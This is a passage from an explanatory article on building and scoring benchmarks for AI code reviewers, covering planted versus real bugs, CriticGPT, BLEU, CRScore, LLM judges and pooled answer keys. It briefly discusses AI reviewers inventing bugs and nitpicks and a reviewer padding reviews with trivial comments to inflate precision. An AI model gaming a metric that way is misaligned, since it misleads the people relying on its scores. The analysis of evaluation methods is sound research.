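These errors are common. In a study whose abstract appears in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Reproducibility and Credibility in Empirical Software Engineering* (2021), researchers measured F-scores between 0.44 and 0.77 for algorithms based on SZZ, with at most 63% true positives. Testing the method is also difficult because it requires an independent record of which change caused each bug. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021) describes a sensible way to get one, which is to use fixes where the developers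 named the commit that introduced the bug. A benchmark could use the same fixes for its answer key, but it would have fewer items, and they would probably be the bugs whose cause was easiest to see.

Zeng and colleagues used SZZ for the opposite purpose, to check that the pull requests they considered clean had no bugs. They ran it to find bugs that reviewers had missed and someone had fixed later, then removed the pull requests that had introduced them. Knowing that SZZ makes errors, they also had people check the sample afterwards. A pull request can still pass this screen because nobody has found its bug yet.

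### Flaws planted on purpose

A benchmark builder who plants a flaw knows what and where it is. The original can also serve as the correct version in a matched pair, where the reviewer sees the flawed and correct versions separately.

The easiest way to plant flaws is automatic mutation. A program applies simple rules, called mutation operators, such as "replace `<` with `<=`" or "delete a statement", and each result is called a mutant. The program can make thousands of mutants in minutes, but it doesn't check whether each one is a real flaw. If `count` can never be negative, changing `count > 0` to `count != 0` has no effect, and a reviewer who correctly reports no bug would lose points if the answer key listed the change as one.

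A language model can plant flaws that depend on what the code is for. Qodo's *How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review* describes a benchmark made this way, with 100 pull requests and 580 issues. Qodo, which sells AI code review, says that benchmarks built from later fixes often have only one bug per item and ignore code quality. Its researchers started with merged pull requests that nobody had reverted or quickly patched. They compiled each project's coding rules and had a model edit the pull request to break some of them without changing what the program does. They then added one to three functional bugs, such as a race condition (a bug that depends on which of two operations finishes first). Finally, they looked for flaws that were already in the code and added those to the answer key.

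Each pull request has at most three functional bugs, so at least 280 of the 580 issues must be broken rules or natural flaws. The benchmark therefore largely tests whether a tool enforces a project's conventions. Qodo ran its own tool against seven others and ranked it first, with an F1 of 0.60. All the tools could read the rules and ran with their default settings, and the reviews are public, which is more open than vendors usually are. But Qodo chose what counts as an issue, and a company that cared only about bugs would have built a different answer key.

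People can also plant flaws by hand. This is slow and expensive, but they can make a bug as subtle as they like and can explain it. The usual worry about planted flaws, whatever the method, is that they don't resemble the mistakes that programmers or models make by accident.

### Planted bugs against real ones

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, compared the two directly. (This is a different Kumar from the author of SWE-PRBench.) They made 100 planted bugs by applying 13 mutation operators to eight code templates, and collected 50 real pull requests that fixed bugs in well-known projects such as React and Flask. The five models' F1 scores could hardly be further apart:

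| Model | Planted bugs | Real pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.847 | 0.066 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.804 | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.796 | 0.050 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 0.774 | 0.008 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.753 | 0.038 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that tests with only synthetic bugs overstate what models can do by an order of magnitude. Such tests probably do overstate it, but the size of the gap is doubtful because the planted bugs and the real ones also differ in many other ways.

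One difference is diff length, with a median of 5 lines in the planted set and 117 in the real set. Kumar and colleagues call diff size the dominant predictor of the score, but they can't separate the effect of size from that of origin, because comparing short and long diffs in their data is almost the same as comparing planted and real bugs. All 100 planted items have 40 lines or fewer, and the counts for each size group imply that only two of the real ones have fewer than 50.

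The answer keys differ as well. Each planted bug has a precise entry that the mutation program wrote. For the real pull requests, the key treats every block of code that the fix removed or changed as the location of a bug. This produces many entries, because developers often tidy up code while fixing it and one bug may need edits in several places. Haiku's hits and misses across the whole benchmark add up to 336 entries. If each planted item has one entry, the 50 real pull requests have about 236, or nearly five each. A reviewer who made one comment on each real pull request, correctly naming the bug, would get a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.21 and an F1 of about 0.35.

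Haiku's F1 score of 0.066 still needs an explanation. Haiku made about 100 comments on the real pull requests, so its score implies that about 11 of them matched an entry in the key. If the key had contained one entry per pull request and Haiku had made the same 11 matches, its F1 would have been about 0.15. The inflated key might therefore have lowered Haiku's score by a factor of about two.

A more basic problem may be that the models were reviewing correct code. The diff of a bug-fix pull request removes the bug, so for a fair test the researchers would have to reverse it, making it appear to add the bug. Kumar and colleagues don't say that they did this. If they didn't, a model that found nothing wrong gave the right answer.

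The same paper provides the best evidence that the answer key or the set-up affects scores. Kumar and colleagues also ran Haiku and Sonnet on a benchmark from the company Martian, which has 50 real pull requests and 136 comments that people selected as correct. Haiku's F1 was 0.364, more than five times its score on the other real pull requests, and Sonnet's rose from 0.050 to 0.271. The code and the judge were different too, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the key, but real code alone clearly doesn't push these models' scores to near zero. Haiku's score on planted bugs is about 2.3 times its score on Martian's benchmark, which seems a more believable estimate of how much small planted bugs inflate scores than the factor of nearly 13 in the table.

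The ranking of the models doesn't carry over well either. Minimax came second on planted bugs and last on real ones, while GPT-5.4 mini went from last to third. The scores on real bugs are so low, though, that a few matches can decide the order. When Kumar and colleagues combined Haiku's findings with those of a second model, recall fell from 0.293 to 0.226 or less. Adding findings can't lower recall if the scoring stays the same, so something in the scoring must have changed, which is a reason to be wary of the details.

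### What software testing knows about mutants

Software testers have relied on planted bugs, called mutants, for much longer. They often judge a set of tests by the share of mutants it catches, assuming that tests that catch mutants also catch real bugs. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) checked this assumption in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, using 357 real bugs from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants.

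For each real bug, Just and colleagues compared the developers' tests with and without the one that exposes the bug. If mutants resemble real bugs, the extra test should also catch some mutants that the others missed. It did for 73% of the bugs. They went through the other 95 by hand and concluded that 25 needed a stronger version of an existing mutation operator, for example one that replaces a search for the first dot in a name with a search for the last. Seven needed a new operator, and for the remaining 63, or about 17% of all the bugs, no obvious operator would work.

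They also generated 35,141 sets of tests automatically and found that the sets that caught more mutants were more likely to catch the real bug. This link was stronger than the link between statement coverage (the share of the program's statements that the tests run) and catching the bug. It also held when they compared sets only on code that both covered.

The 2014 results are good support for using mutants to compare tests, but they apply only partly to reviewers. Unlike a test, which only runs the program, a reviewer reads the code and may notice a mutated line just because no sensible programmer would have written it. The results suggest that mutants break programs in many of the same ways as real bugs, but they don't show whether mutants are equally hard to see.

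Andrews (2005) found that mutants were similar to real faults, but bugs that people had planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones.

### Bugs planted by hand for CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's CriticGPT study, used hand-planted bugs on a large scale and tested the same reviewers on natural bugs too. The models are long out of date, but the design is still instructive. The researchers wanted to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers, because OpenAI trained the model on those ratings and the contractors were missing bugs.

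OpenAI gave contractors code, mostly Python, that ChatGPT had written in response to real requests. Each contractor edited the code to insert a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. OpenAI also asked contractors to run an existing AI critic three times and confirm that it missed the bug at least once. This rule made the bugs noticeably subtler, even though OpenAI didn't strictly enforce it.

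The same contractor then ranked three AI critiques of the code alongside their own description of the bug. OpenAI trained a second model to predict such rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that score highly on this model. For most of the tests, a search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques per item and picked one based on its predicted score plus a bonus for each problem it raised. A larger bonus produced longer, more thorough critiques.

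The contractors who served as the human comparison reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per item. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mostly to the contractors making fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques of this code to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

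The natural bugs were mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself and that an earlier rater had pointed out. The preference for CriticGPT over people was smaller on these bugs, at 63%. Human critiques were more often complete on natural bugs than on planted ones, and the natural bugs were less severe. So the planted bugs were harder than the natural ones, at least for people, while the small mutations in the 2026 comparison were probably much easier. The difficulty of a planted bug depends on who plants it and how hard they try to hide it.

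However, training on planted bugs taught CriticGPT to leave out kinds of error that were rare among them. As a result, without the search procedure, it improved more on planted bugs than on natural ones, and on natural bugs it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT. Developers who tune a review agent to do well on a benchmark of planted bugs could run into the same problem without noticing, unless they also test it on something else.

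Both models invented bugs and raised nitpicks far more often than people did, though CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. In one example, CriticGPT correctly found that a function meant to keep users inside one folder could let them reach files outside it. It also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although nobody had asked for anything else. Critiques with more claims were generally more likely to include both the real bug and a false one.

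McAleese and colleagues also had contractors work with CriticGPT by giving them its critiques to edit. Contractors often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and more thorough than those of people working alone. They had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's critiques, but more false claims than those of unaided people. Raters preferred the edited critiques to those of unaided people 60% of the time.

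The natural bugs in these comparisons were limited to those a person had already spotted. Answer keys made from review comments have the same limitation. Two other experiments avoided it. In one, OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the critique lowered the answer's rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters without critiques did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT was evidently finding some flaws that the first rater had missed, although it had also chosen which answers the contractors looked at again, and about three quarters of the problems it reported led to no substantial change in rating.

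The other experiment used difficult programming-contest problems, where a set of tests decides whether a solution is right. Contractors saw one passing and one failing solution, both written by ChatGPT, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. An early version of the critic reviewed both solutions for them. Nobody had planted the bugs or already spotted them. The critic's help made no significant difference.

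## How is a reviewer's comment matched to a known flaw?

With an answer key in hand, the builders still have to decide which comments match which entries. Take the subscription-reminder program again, and suppose that the key has this entry for the changed line: "Customers with exactly seven days left get no reminder." Two reviewers comment on that line:

- Comment A: "The comparison should be <=, or anyone expiring in a week is skipped."
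- Comment B: "Customers with seven days left get a reminder, but 7 should be a named constant."

Comment A names the true cause. Comment B is a complaint about style, and it also gets the program's behaviour wrong, since those customers get nothing. A benchmark can compare a comment with the key by line, by wording or by meaning, and the choice decides who gets the credit:

| Method | Comment A | Comment B |
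|---|---|---|
| Same line as the entry | match | match |
| Shared wording (BLEU, from 0 to 1) | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Same meaning | match | no match |

### Matching by line and by wording

Matching by line takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but a reviewer can comment on the right line and still miss the flaw. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens for files in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* Their benchmark, CRBugBench, consists of pull requests that each introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Across six leading models, 80.2% of reviews commented on the file with the bug, but only 56.2% identified the bug. If the benchmark had given credit for commenting on the right file, about three in ten of its hits would have been false. Matching by line is stricter than matching by file, but it still gives comments A and B the same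 score.

Matching by wording was the usual method in early research on automatic code review. CodeReviewer, a model and dataset that Li and colleagues released in 2022, pairs each code change with one comment by a human reviewer and scores the model's comment by how closely its text resembles the human one. The measure is BLEU, which researchers developed for machine translation. BLEU takes the share of the comment's words that also appear in the reference text, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares in a geometric mean. It also penalises comments that are shorter than the reference. For comment B, the calculation is:

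- single words: 7 of 15
- runs of two: 4 of 14
- runs of three: 2 of 13
- runs of four: 1 of 12 ("seven days left get")
- BLEU = (7/15 × 4/14 × 2/13 × 1/12)^(1/4) ≈ 0.20

Comment A has no words in common with the entry, so it scores zero.

The example is invented, but the same problem occurs with real comments. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to a library for building Telegram bots. A human reviewer pointed out that a new check on keyboard layouts could crash on the input `[1]`. OpenAI's Codex made the same point and listed two more problematic inputs, but its comment got a BLEU score of 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 100. Zhang and colleagues also tried an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It gave a similarity of 55, which doesn't clearly indicate either a match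 or a miss.

BLEU can also give a reasonable comment a low score when there is only one human comment to compare it with. Most changes give a reviewer several things to object to, and the human picked one. *CRScore* (Naik, Alenius and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a change that converts an identifier to text and compares it with a string of zeros. The human reviewer asked whether the conversion would slow the program down. A model's comment described the comparison as an odd condition that would rarely be true. This was also a reasonable point to raise, but the comment got a BLEU score of 0.05.

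Naik and colleagues collected nine systems' reviews of 300 code changes. The systems ranged from a simple text-retrieval program to GPT-3.5. Two of the researchers rated the reviews from 1 to 5, and the team calculated the Spearman correlation between these ratings and each automatic score. This correlation is 1 if two rankings have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. For BLEU it was −0.0001, so BLEU was no better than chance for choosing between two reviews. The best of the text-overlap measures reached 0.21.

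The human comments weren't very good targets either. Raters scored their relevance at 2.13 out of 5 on average, barely above the average for the nine systems (1.99) and well below GPT-3.5 (2.90). A model that reproduced every human comment word for word would have had a perfect BLEU score but an average relevance rating of only 2.13.

### Scoring without a human comment

Naik and colleagues responded by dropping the human comment altogether. Their measure, CRScore, generates its own list of things that a review could talk about and checks how well the review covers it:

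1. A small language model reads the diff and writes a list of claims about what the change does and what it might lead to. Conventional code-checking tools add any problems they find, such as unused variables.
2. An embedding model compares every sentence of the review with every item on the list. A pair counts as a match if its similarity is above 0.73.
3. Conciseness is the share of the review's sentences that match an item, and comprehensiveness is the share of items that match a sentence. The overall score, relevance, is the harmonic mean of the two.

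These correspond to precision, recall and F1, with the generated list in place of an answer key. CRScore's relevance score had a correlation of 0.54 with the human ratings. Its ranking of the nine systems had a correlation of 0.95 with the raters' ranking. Averaging over 300 reviews evens out many of the errors in scoring individual reviews.

The 0.54 may be slightly too high, because the raters worked from a corrected copy of the list that CRScore itself uses, so their ratings and its scores were partly based on the same items. Naik and colleagues don't think this biased the ratings, because the raters could add and remove items first. The matching step is also weak. When the raters marked which items each review addressed, only 52% of the matches at the chosen threshold were correct, and the method found 69% of the true ones. It tended to give too much credit to reviews that quoted code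 and too little to short questions like "Why do we need these imports".

A bigger problem for a test of flaw-finding is that most items on the list aren't flaws. The sentence "This change emails customers who have fewer than seven days left" could earn credit by matching a claim about the reminder program, though it only describes the change. And if neither the small model nor the checking tools flag the seven-day slip, comment A may match nothing and lower the reviewer's score. CRScore is therefore better suited to measuring whether a review is on topic than whether it is right.

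### Language models as judges

In the same experiment, GPT-4o did better than CRScore. Naik and colleagues gave GPT-4o the human comment and asked it to grade the review, and its grades correlated with the ratings at 0.61. The model that CRScore is built on reached only 0.27 as the judge, so this way of grading depends on a capable model, though such models are now easy to get.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, print their judge's instructions in full. The items come from SWE-bench bugs that the team traced back to the pull requests that introduced them. For each comment, the judge receives a description of the known bug, the names of the files that the fix changed, and the comment with its file and line. It chooses one of three labels and gives a brief reason:

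- bug hit, if the comment identifies or relates to the known bug
- valid suggestion, if it makes a good point about something else
- noise, if it is wrong, irrelevant or impossible to act on

The labels produce two scores. The detection rate is the share of pull requests in which at least one comment is a bug hit. The usefulness rate is the share of all comments that are either bug hits or valid suggestions.

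The judge can recognise a bug hit by comparing two short texts that it is given. But to tell a valid suggestion from noise, it has to determine whether the comment is true, and the instructions don't include the code. If a comment reports a missing error check in another function, the judge can only go by how plausible that sounds.

Pereira and colleagues had three judges label the same comments, and the judges' scores differ just as one would expect. These are the results for comments that GPT-5-mini wrote in a single pass:

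| Judge | Known bugs detected | Comments rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.9% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.3% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.0% | 36.6% |

A team might buy the tool if it read only the first row, or decide that the tool was a waste of time if it read only the last.

The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. A vague comment such as "this condition looks wrong for some customers" relates to the seven-day slip, so it could count as a bug hit under the standard instructions. Pereira and colleagues also wrote a strict version, in which a bug hit must mention the same defect, edge case, incorrect behaviour or logical flaw, and a lenient version, which tells the judge to be "generous but honest" and leaves the labels undefined. They tried all three versions on two sets of comments by GPT-5.2. For each judge and set, changing the instructions moved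 the detection rate by at most 7.5 percentage points, but the usefulness rate by 37 to 64 points.

GPT-5.4 judged comments more harshly under the lenient instructions than under the strict or standard ones. It rated 35% of the single-pass comments useful under the lenient version, 94% under the strict one and 99% under the standard one. This is probably because the standard version tells the judge to choose "noise" only when a comment is really annoying or unhelpful, and the lenient version has no such line. Builders apparently can't tell how strict a rubric is from its name or tone without trying it.

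Changing the instructions also lowered the detection rate from 29.3% to 21.8%, a loss of about a quarter of the detected bugs. The choice of judge can also change the ranking. When the models reviewed each pull request repeatedly and revised their own comments, Claude's labels put GPT-5.2 ahead of GPT-5-mini, by 32.2% to 28.2%, while the other two judges put GPT-5-mini ahead. The differences are small enough to be noise, but a leaderboard with one judge would not have shown the disagreement.

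For this reason, some benchmarks use a panel of judges. In CRBugBench, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash each decide whether a comment matches the known bug, and the majority decision is used. Yang and colleagues chose models from three companies because a judge may favour comments by a model from its own family. If each judge misjudged about 10% of comments, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would misjudge about 2.8%. Real judges have similar training and probably misjudge the same comments, so the true gain is smaller, and a human check like the one in Mahmud's audit is still useful.

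If a judge labels comments one at a time, five rewordings of comment A could also count as five correct findings, and the single comment "the reminder logic is wrong" could be matched to all three entries in the key. For SWE-PRBench, Kumar pairs each model comment with at most one human comment, and each human comment with at most one model comment. He also defines a match more narrowly than Pereira and colleagues do. Both comments must be about the same underlying issue in the same file or area, and must call for the same kind of code change.

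### How far judges agree with people

Benchmark builders usually check a judge by having people label some of the same comments. The simplest measure is the share of comments on which they agree, but that share can be high by chance. Suppose that nine out of ten comments match nothing in the key, and that two raters, without reading the comments, each answer "no match" at random nine times out of ten. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of comments.

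Cohen's kappa, which Zeng and colleagues used for their student annotators, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement no better than chance gives a kappa of 0, which is what the careless raters get. In a real example from SWE-PRBench, Kumar compared 30 of the judge's labels (ten each of confirmed, plausible and fabricated) with labels from a second, blind pass that used the same rubric. The two sets of labels matched on 25 of the 30 comments, or 83.3%. Because the judge had used each label a third of the time, chance alone would produce agreement on a third of the comments. Kappa is therefore (0.833 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.75.

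These are the figures that three recent benchmarks report. Fleiss' kappa is a version of the measure for more than two raters.

| Source | Decision | Who is compared | Comments or reviews | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | match or no match | panel and people | 40 | not given | 0.89 |
| Yang and colleagues | match or no match | three judges | not given | not given | 0.95 (Fleiss) |
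| Kumar | three labels | judge and blind second pass | 30 | 83.3% | 0.75 |
| Kumar | three labels | two judges | 127 | 78.7% | 0.62 |
| Pereira and colleagues | three labels | judge and majority of three experts | 60 | 71.7% | not given |
| Pereira and colleagues | three labels | pairs of experts | 60 | 48% to 75% | not given |

The 71.7% isn't directly comparable with the kappas above because it isn't corrected for chance agreement. The judge in that study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, used the three labels almost equally often, so chance agreement should be near a third, which would put kappa a little below 0.6.

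Agreement is highest on the yes-or-no question, which is easier because a rater only has to compare the comment with the description of the known bug. Raters judging usefulness have no such reference. One comment in Pereira and colleagues' sample warned that some new code would fail on versions of Python older than 2.7, if the project still supported any. It was labelled noise, but someone who maintained a system on an old version of Python might have called it the most useful comment in the review.

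The comparison is imperfect because the benchmarks used different comments, raters and models, and samples of 30 to 60 are small. Most of Claude's disagreements with the expert majority were over comments that the experts had labelled as bug hits and Claude had labelled as only valid suggestions. Mistakes like these lower the detection rate, and Claude gave the lowest detection rate of the three judges for eight of the nine systems tested.

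High agreement among the judges also doesn't guarantee that they are right. The agreement of 0.95 that Yang and colleagues report means that the three models rarely disagreed, so the vote seldom changed the outcome. All three could still have made the same mistakes, and only the comparison with people can show whether they did.

The experts disagree with each other on a quarter to half of the comments, so it is unclear whose labels the judge should match. Pereira and colleagues therefore also used a test that leaves out one expert at a time and compares how well the judge and that expert agree with the other two. The test gives the judge a head start because it is cheaper and faster than an expert. With a head start of 0.2 or less (on a scale from 0 to 1), the judge couldn't replace any of the three experts. With 0.3 it could replace two, and with 0.5 all three. Pereira and colleagues consider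 0.3 reasonable for such slow and difficult labelling, and conclude that the judge is a justified substitute. A reader who cares more about accuracy than cost could conclude from the same results that it isn't.

### Scoring by execution

Anthropic's test of logic bugs needed no judge, because a program could compare what the old and fixed code did with an input. Nobody can run a review comment, but a coding agent can act on it, and a program can then test the result. This is the idea behind c-CRAB, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built from comments by human reviewers:

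1. GPT-5.2 went through 1,313 comments on 671 pull requests and kept the 595 that raised something specific enough to test.
2. It then tried to turn each comment into a test that failed on the code under review and passed on the version in which the developers had dealt with the comment. It succeeded for 481, with up to three attempts each.
3. Claude Code, an agent running the model Sonnet 4.6, revised the code with the human comment as its guide and without seeing the test. Zhang and colleagues kept the 234 comments, on 184 pull requests, for which the revised code passed.

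To score a review tool, the benchmark gives the tool's comments to the same coding agent in place of the human reviewer's. If the revised code passes the test, the tool gets credit for raising the same point as the human reviewer.

| Review tool | Comments per pull request | Passed, tests that run the code (42) | Passed, tests that inspect its text (192) | Passed, all tests (234) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
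| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin Review | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

Together the four tools passed 41.5% of the tests. Human reviewers scored 100% only because step 3 removed every comment that didn't lead to a pass.

The two middle columns matter more than the total. Only 42 of the tests run the code and check what it does. The other 192 search the source text for a particular change. Codex comes last overall but ties for first on the tests that run the code, with a quarter as many comments as Claude Code. Nearly all of the gap between the two tools comes from the tests that search the text, which are the most likely to fail a valid comment.

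Zhang and colleagues give an example of such a failure. A pull request in the analytics product PostHog added a field for a list of column names, with a limit of 200 characters. The human reviewer wanted a text field without a limit, because somebody might enter three names of 60 characters each. Those names would total 180 characters, which is within the limit. Claude Code also warned that the limit could cut off long names or stop them from being saved, and suggested raising it to 400, as in a similar field. The test looks for the word `TextField` in the source, so the comment failed, although an LLM judge had counted it as a match.

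Zhang and colleagues see this as a strength, since a higher limit only postpones the problem. That is fair if the aim is to measure whether a review leads to the fix the human reviewer wanted. But as a test of finding flaws, the method marks a correct diagnosis as a miss because of the suggested remedy. Two of the paper's authors checked whether 50 of the tests captured the original comments, and they agreed on 84%. The other cases included tests that covered only part of a comment and tests tied too closely to one implementation.

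The coding agent can also cause errors, by misunderstanding a correct comment or making a mistake while acting on it. In step 3, the agent failed 247 of the 481 tests, just over half, even with the human comment to guide it, which gives some idea of how often something goes wrong. Removing the items it failed ensures that the agent can act on the human reviewer's wording, but it may still fail when a review tool words the same point differently.

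A review tool can also get credit for a flaw it missed, because the agent may notice and fix that flaw on its own while revising the code. Running the agent with an empty review would show how many of the tests it passes without help.

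## How should real flaws missing from the answer key be counted?

All of these scoring methods depend on what the builders already know about a change. Nobody knows every flaw in a real change, so a reviewer can make a correct finding that isn't in the key, and the simplest scoring rule counts it as a false alarm. (In Anthropic's test of logic bugs, the 316 extra bugs that the models found cost them nothing, but earned them nothing either.)

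Take the reviewer who made five comments on the subscription-reminder program, two of which matched the key's three entries. Suppose that the last comment, instead of a groundless worry about `days_left` being text, had been "The email still says 'Your subscription ends today', which is now wrong for most people who get it." The program used to email customers only on their last day, and nobody updated the wording. The builders overlooked this flaw because the email's text is in a file that the diff doesn't touch. The reviewer's score now depends on how the benchmark treats the extra finding:

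| The fourth flaw counts as | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a false alarm | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| a correct finding, but not an entry in the key | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| a correct finding and a new entry in the key | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Adding an entry to the key also changes every other reviewer's score. For a reviewer who found the same two flaws from the original key but missed the outdated wording, recall drops from 0.67 to 0.50.

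Counting every reported flaw that is missing from the answer key as a false alarm penalizes the best reviewers most. They may often find real flaws that the benchmark's builders missed, and so look more careless than weak reviewers who report only obvious ones.

### Credit for precision only

LangChain, which sells tools for building AI agents, uses the rule in the middle row. *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench* (Hollon, 2026) describes the company's benchmark of 59 tasks with 64 known issues, which come from comments that trusted reviewers left on LangChain's own code. An LLM judge decides whether each of an agent's findings is correct. A correct finding counts towards precision even if it matches nothing in the answer key, but it doesn't add to coverage, LangChain's name for recall. The strongest runs covered about 30% of the known issues, although the agents' findings were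 generally valid. Under the false-alarm rule, the same agents would have had low precision as well as low coverage.

This rule lets a reviewer raise its score by padding a review with safe remarks. If the reviewer of the reminder program adds five true but trivial comments, precision rises from 0.60 to 0.80 and F1 from 0.63 to 0.73, though the author learns nothing useful from them and has twice as much to read. A judge could refuse to credit trivial comments, but judges disagree a lot about what is trivial, as CR-Bench-v2's usefulness rates showed.

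### Merging the findings of many reviewers

Builders can also try to make the answer key more complete before they score anyone. One way is pooling, a method from search engine testing, where nobody can read millions of pages to list every good answer to a query. Testers merge the top results from many search engines and have people judge only those. For a code-review benchmark, builders collect findings from many reviewers, merge those that describe the same flaw and keep the valid ones.

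In October 2026, GitHub released a benchmark of this kind, also called ReviewBench but unrelated to LangChain's. Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026) describe its answer key as "multi-source ground truth" in *ReviewBench*. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test*, the benchmark has 219 pull requests from 187 public projects in 19 programming languages. Its mix of languages and project sizes mirrors GitHub as a whole, but the builders deliberately included fewer tiny single-file changes and more medium-sized and large pull requests.

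They built the key, which GitHub calls the golden set, in three stages:

1. They gathered candidate findings from human reviewers, later changes to the code, analysis tools and AI models.
2. They merged findings that described the same issue.
3. They assessed the merged findings against a shared set of criteria.

The sources partly make up for each other's gaps. Later changes can reveal a bug that the original reviewers missed, and an AI model can report one that nobody has fixed yet.

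GitHub still expects the key to have gaps, so the benchmark gives each agent six scores. Grounded precision, recall and F1 are based only on the key. The augmented versions also give credit for findings outside the key that an AI judge considers valid. GitHub compares agents mainly by grounded recall and uses the augmented scores to assess each agent by itself.

A good reason not to compare agents by augmented recall is that their scores can have different denominators. One natural way to calculate it is to add an agent's valid extra findings both to the flaws it found and to the total. If a reviewer of the reminder program finds two of the three flaws in the key and nine other valid issues, its recall becomes 11/12, or 0.92, even though it missed the emails to former customers. A reviewer that finds the same two flaws and nothing else scores 2/3, or 0.67. Grounded recall has the same denominator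 for every agent.

ReviewBench also lets users choose how much recall should count relative to precision. F1 is a special case of a more general score:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A β above 1 gives more weight to recall, and a β below 1 gives more weight to precision. The original five-comment reviewer and the reviewer who made only one correct comment tied at an F1 of 0.50. With β = 2, the first scores 0.59 and the second 0.38, while with β = 0.5, the first scores 0.43 and the second 0.71. The leaderboard's ranking changes with β, so a team worried about missed bugs and a team that gets too many comments can each get a useful ranking from the same data.

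Developers can practise on a set of 25 pull requests before running their agent three times on all 219. The same AI judge scores every agent, and a maintainer has to approve each submission before its scores appear. After an agent's first entry, ReviewBench publishes a new score only if it beats the old one. This will push published scores up over time even if the agents don't improve, because only the lucky resubmissions will be published. Three runs per submission reduce the effect of luck but don't remove it.

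### Who gets an advantage from a pooled key

A pooled key favours the reviewers who contributed to it. Suppose a change has ten flaws. Reviewers A and B each find four, with two in common, so the pooled key has six entries. A new reviewer, C, then finds five flaws, but only three of them are in the key.

| Reviewer | Share of all ten flaws found | Recall on the pooled key | Precision on the pooled key |
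|---|---|---|---|
| A (contributed) | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| C (newcomer) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

C is the better reviewer, but A scores higher on both measures. All of A's valid findings are in the key, because A put them there. In practice the advantage is smaller, because a model that reviews the change again won't write exactly the same comments. It still has some advantage because it will tend to notice the same kinds of flaws.

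This is awkward for ReviewBench because GitHub sells an AI reviewer, Copilot code review, and part of the golden set comes from AI models. The more of the set that comes from Copilot, or from the models that run it, the less a good grounded score for Copilot means. Augmented scores only partly correct for this. C would get credit for the two extra flaws under them, but GitHub doesn't use them as its main measure for comparing agents.

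A fairer method is to score each reviewer against the key after removing the entries that only that reviewer contributed. Two of the six entries come from A alone. Without them, A has found two of the remaining four, and its recall falls to 0.50, the same as C's. This method requires a record of who found each flaw, so builders of a pooled benchmark should publish the source of every entry.

### A pool checked by people

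In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang and colleagues who built c-CRAB) had people do the validation. The benchmark has 200 pull requests from 50 popular projects in ten programming languages. Each pull request has more than two comments on particular lines, at least one of which led the author to change the code, so human reviewers had already given it some attention.

A language model extracted 391 issues from the human discussions. Six models then reviewed the same pull requests, using both an internal review system and the agent Claude Code. Eighty software engineers with at least two years of industry experience checked 2,145 model-written comments. At least two engineers judged each comment independently, and a core team of six settled disagreements. This review added 1,114 issues to the answer key, for a total of 1,505.

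Human reviewers had therefore raised only 26% of the issues in the final key. A benchmark whose key contained only their comments would have counted the other 1,114 as false alarms, even though the engineers considered them correct. The human reviewers may have noticed some of these issues but not thought them worth mentioning. The engineers checked whether each comment was correct and what type of issue it raised, but not whether the author needed to hear it.

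The engineers also recorded how much context a reviewer would need to raise each issue. The diff was enough for 754 issues, 518 required the whole file, and 233 required other files or information about the pull request. The outdated wording of the reminder email would belong to the last group.

Zhang and colleagues then tested five models, all of which had also supplied candidates for the key. Their precision is surprisingly low given this advantage. The table shows how two of the models did when given the diff with the pull request's title and description, and when working as an agent in Claude Code. The last column isn't in the paper but can be calculated from the other figures, because the number of comments is the number of matches (recall × 1,505) divided by precision.

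| Model and set-up | Recall | Precision | Comments, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extra context | 42.9% | 8.7% | 7,400 |
| GPT-5.2, no extra context | 47.1% | 7.0% | 10,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, agent | 10.1% | 39.9% | 380 |
| GPT-5.2, agent | 3.0% | 9.9% | 450 |

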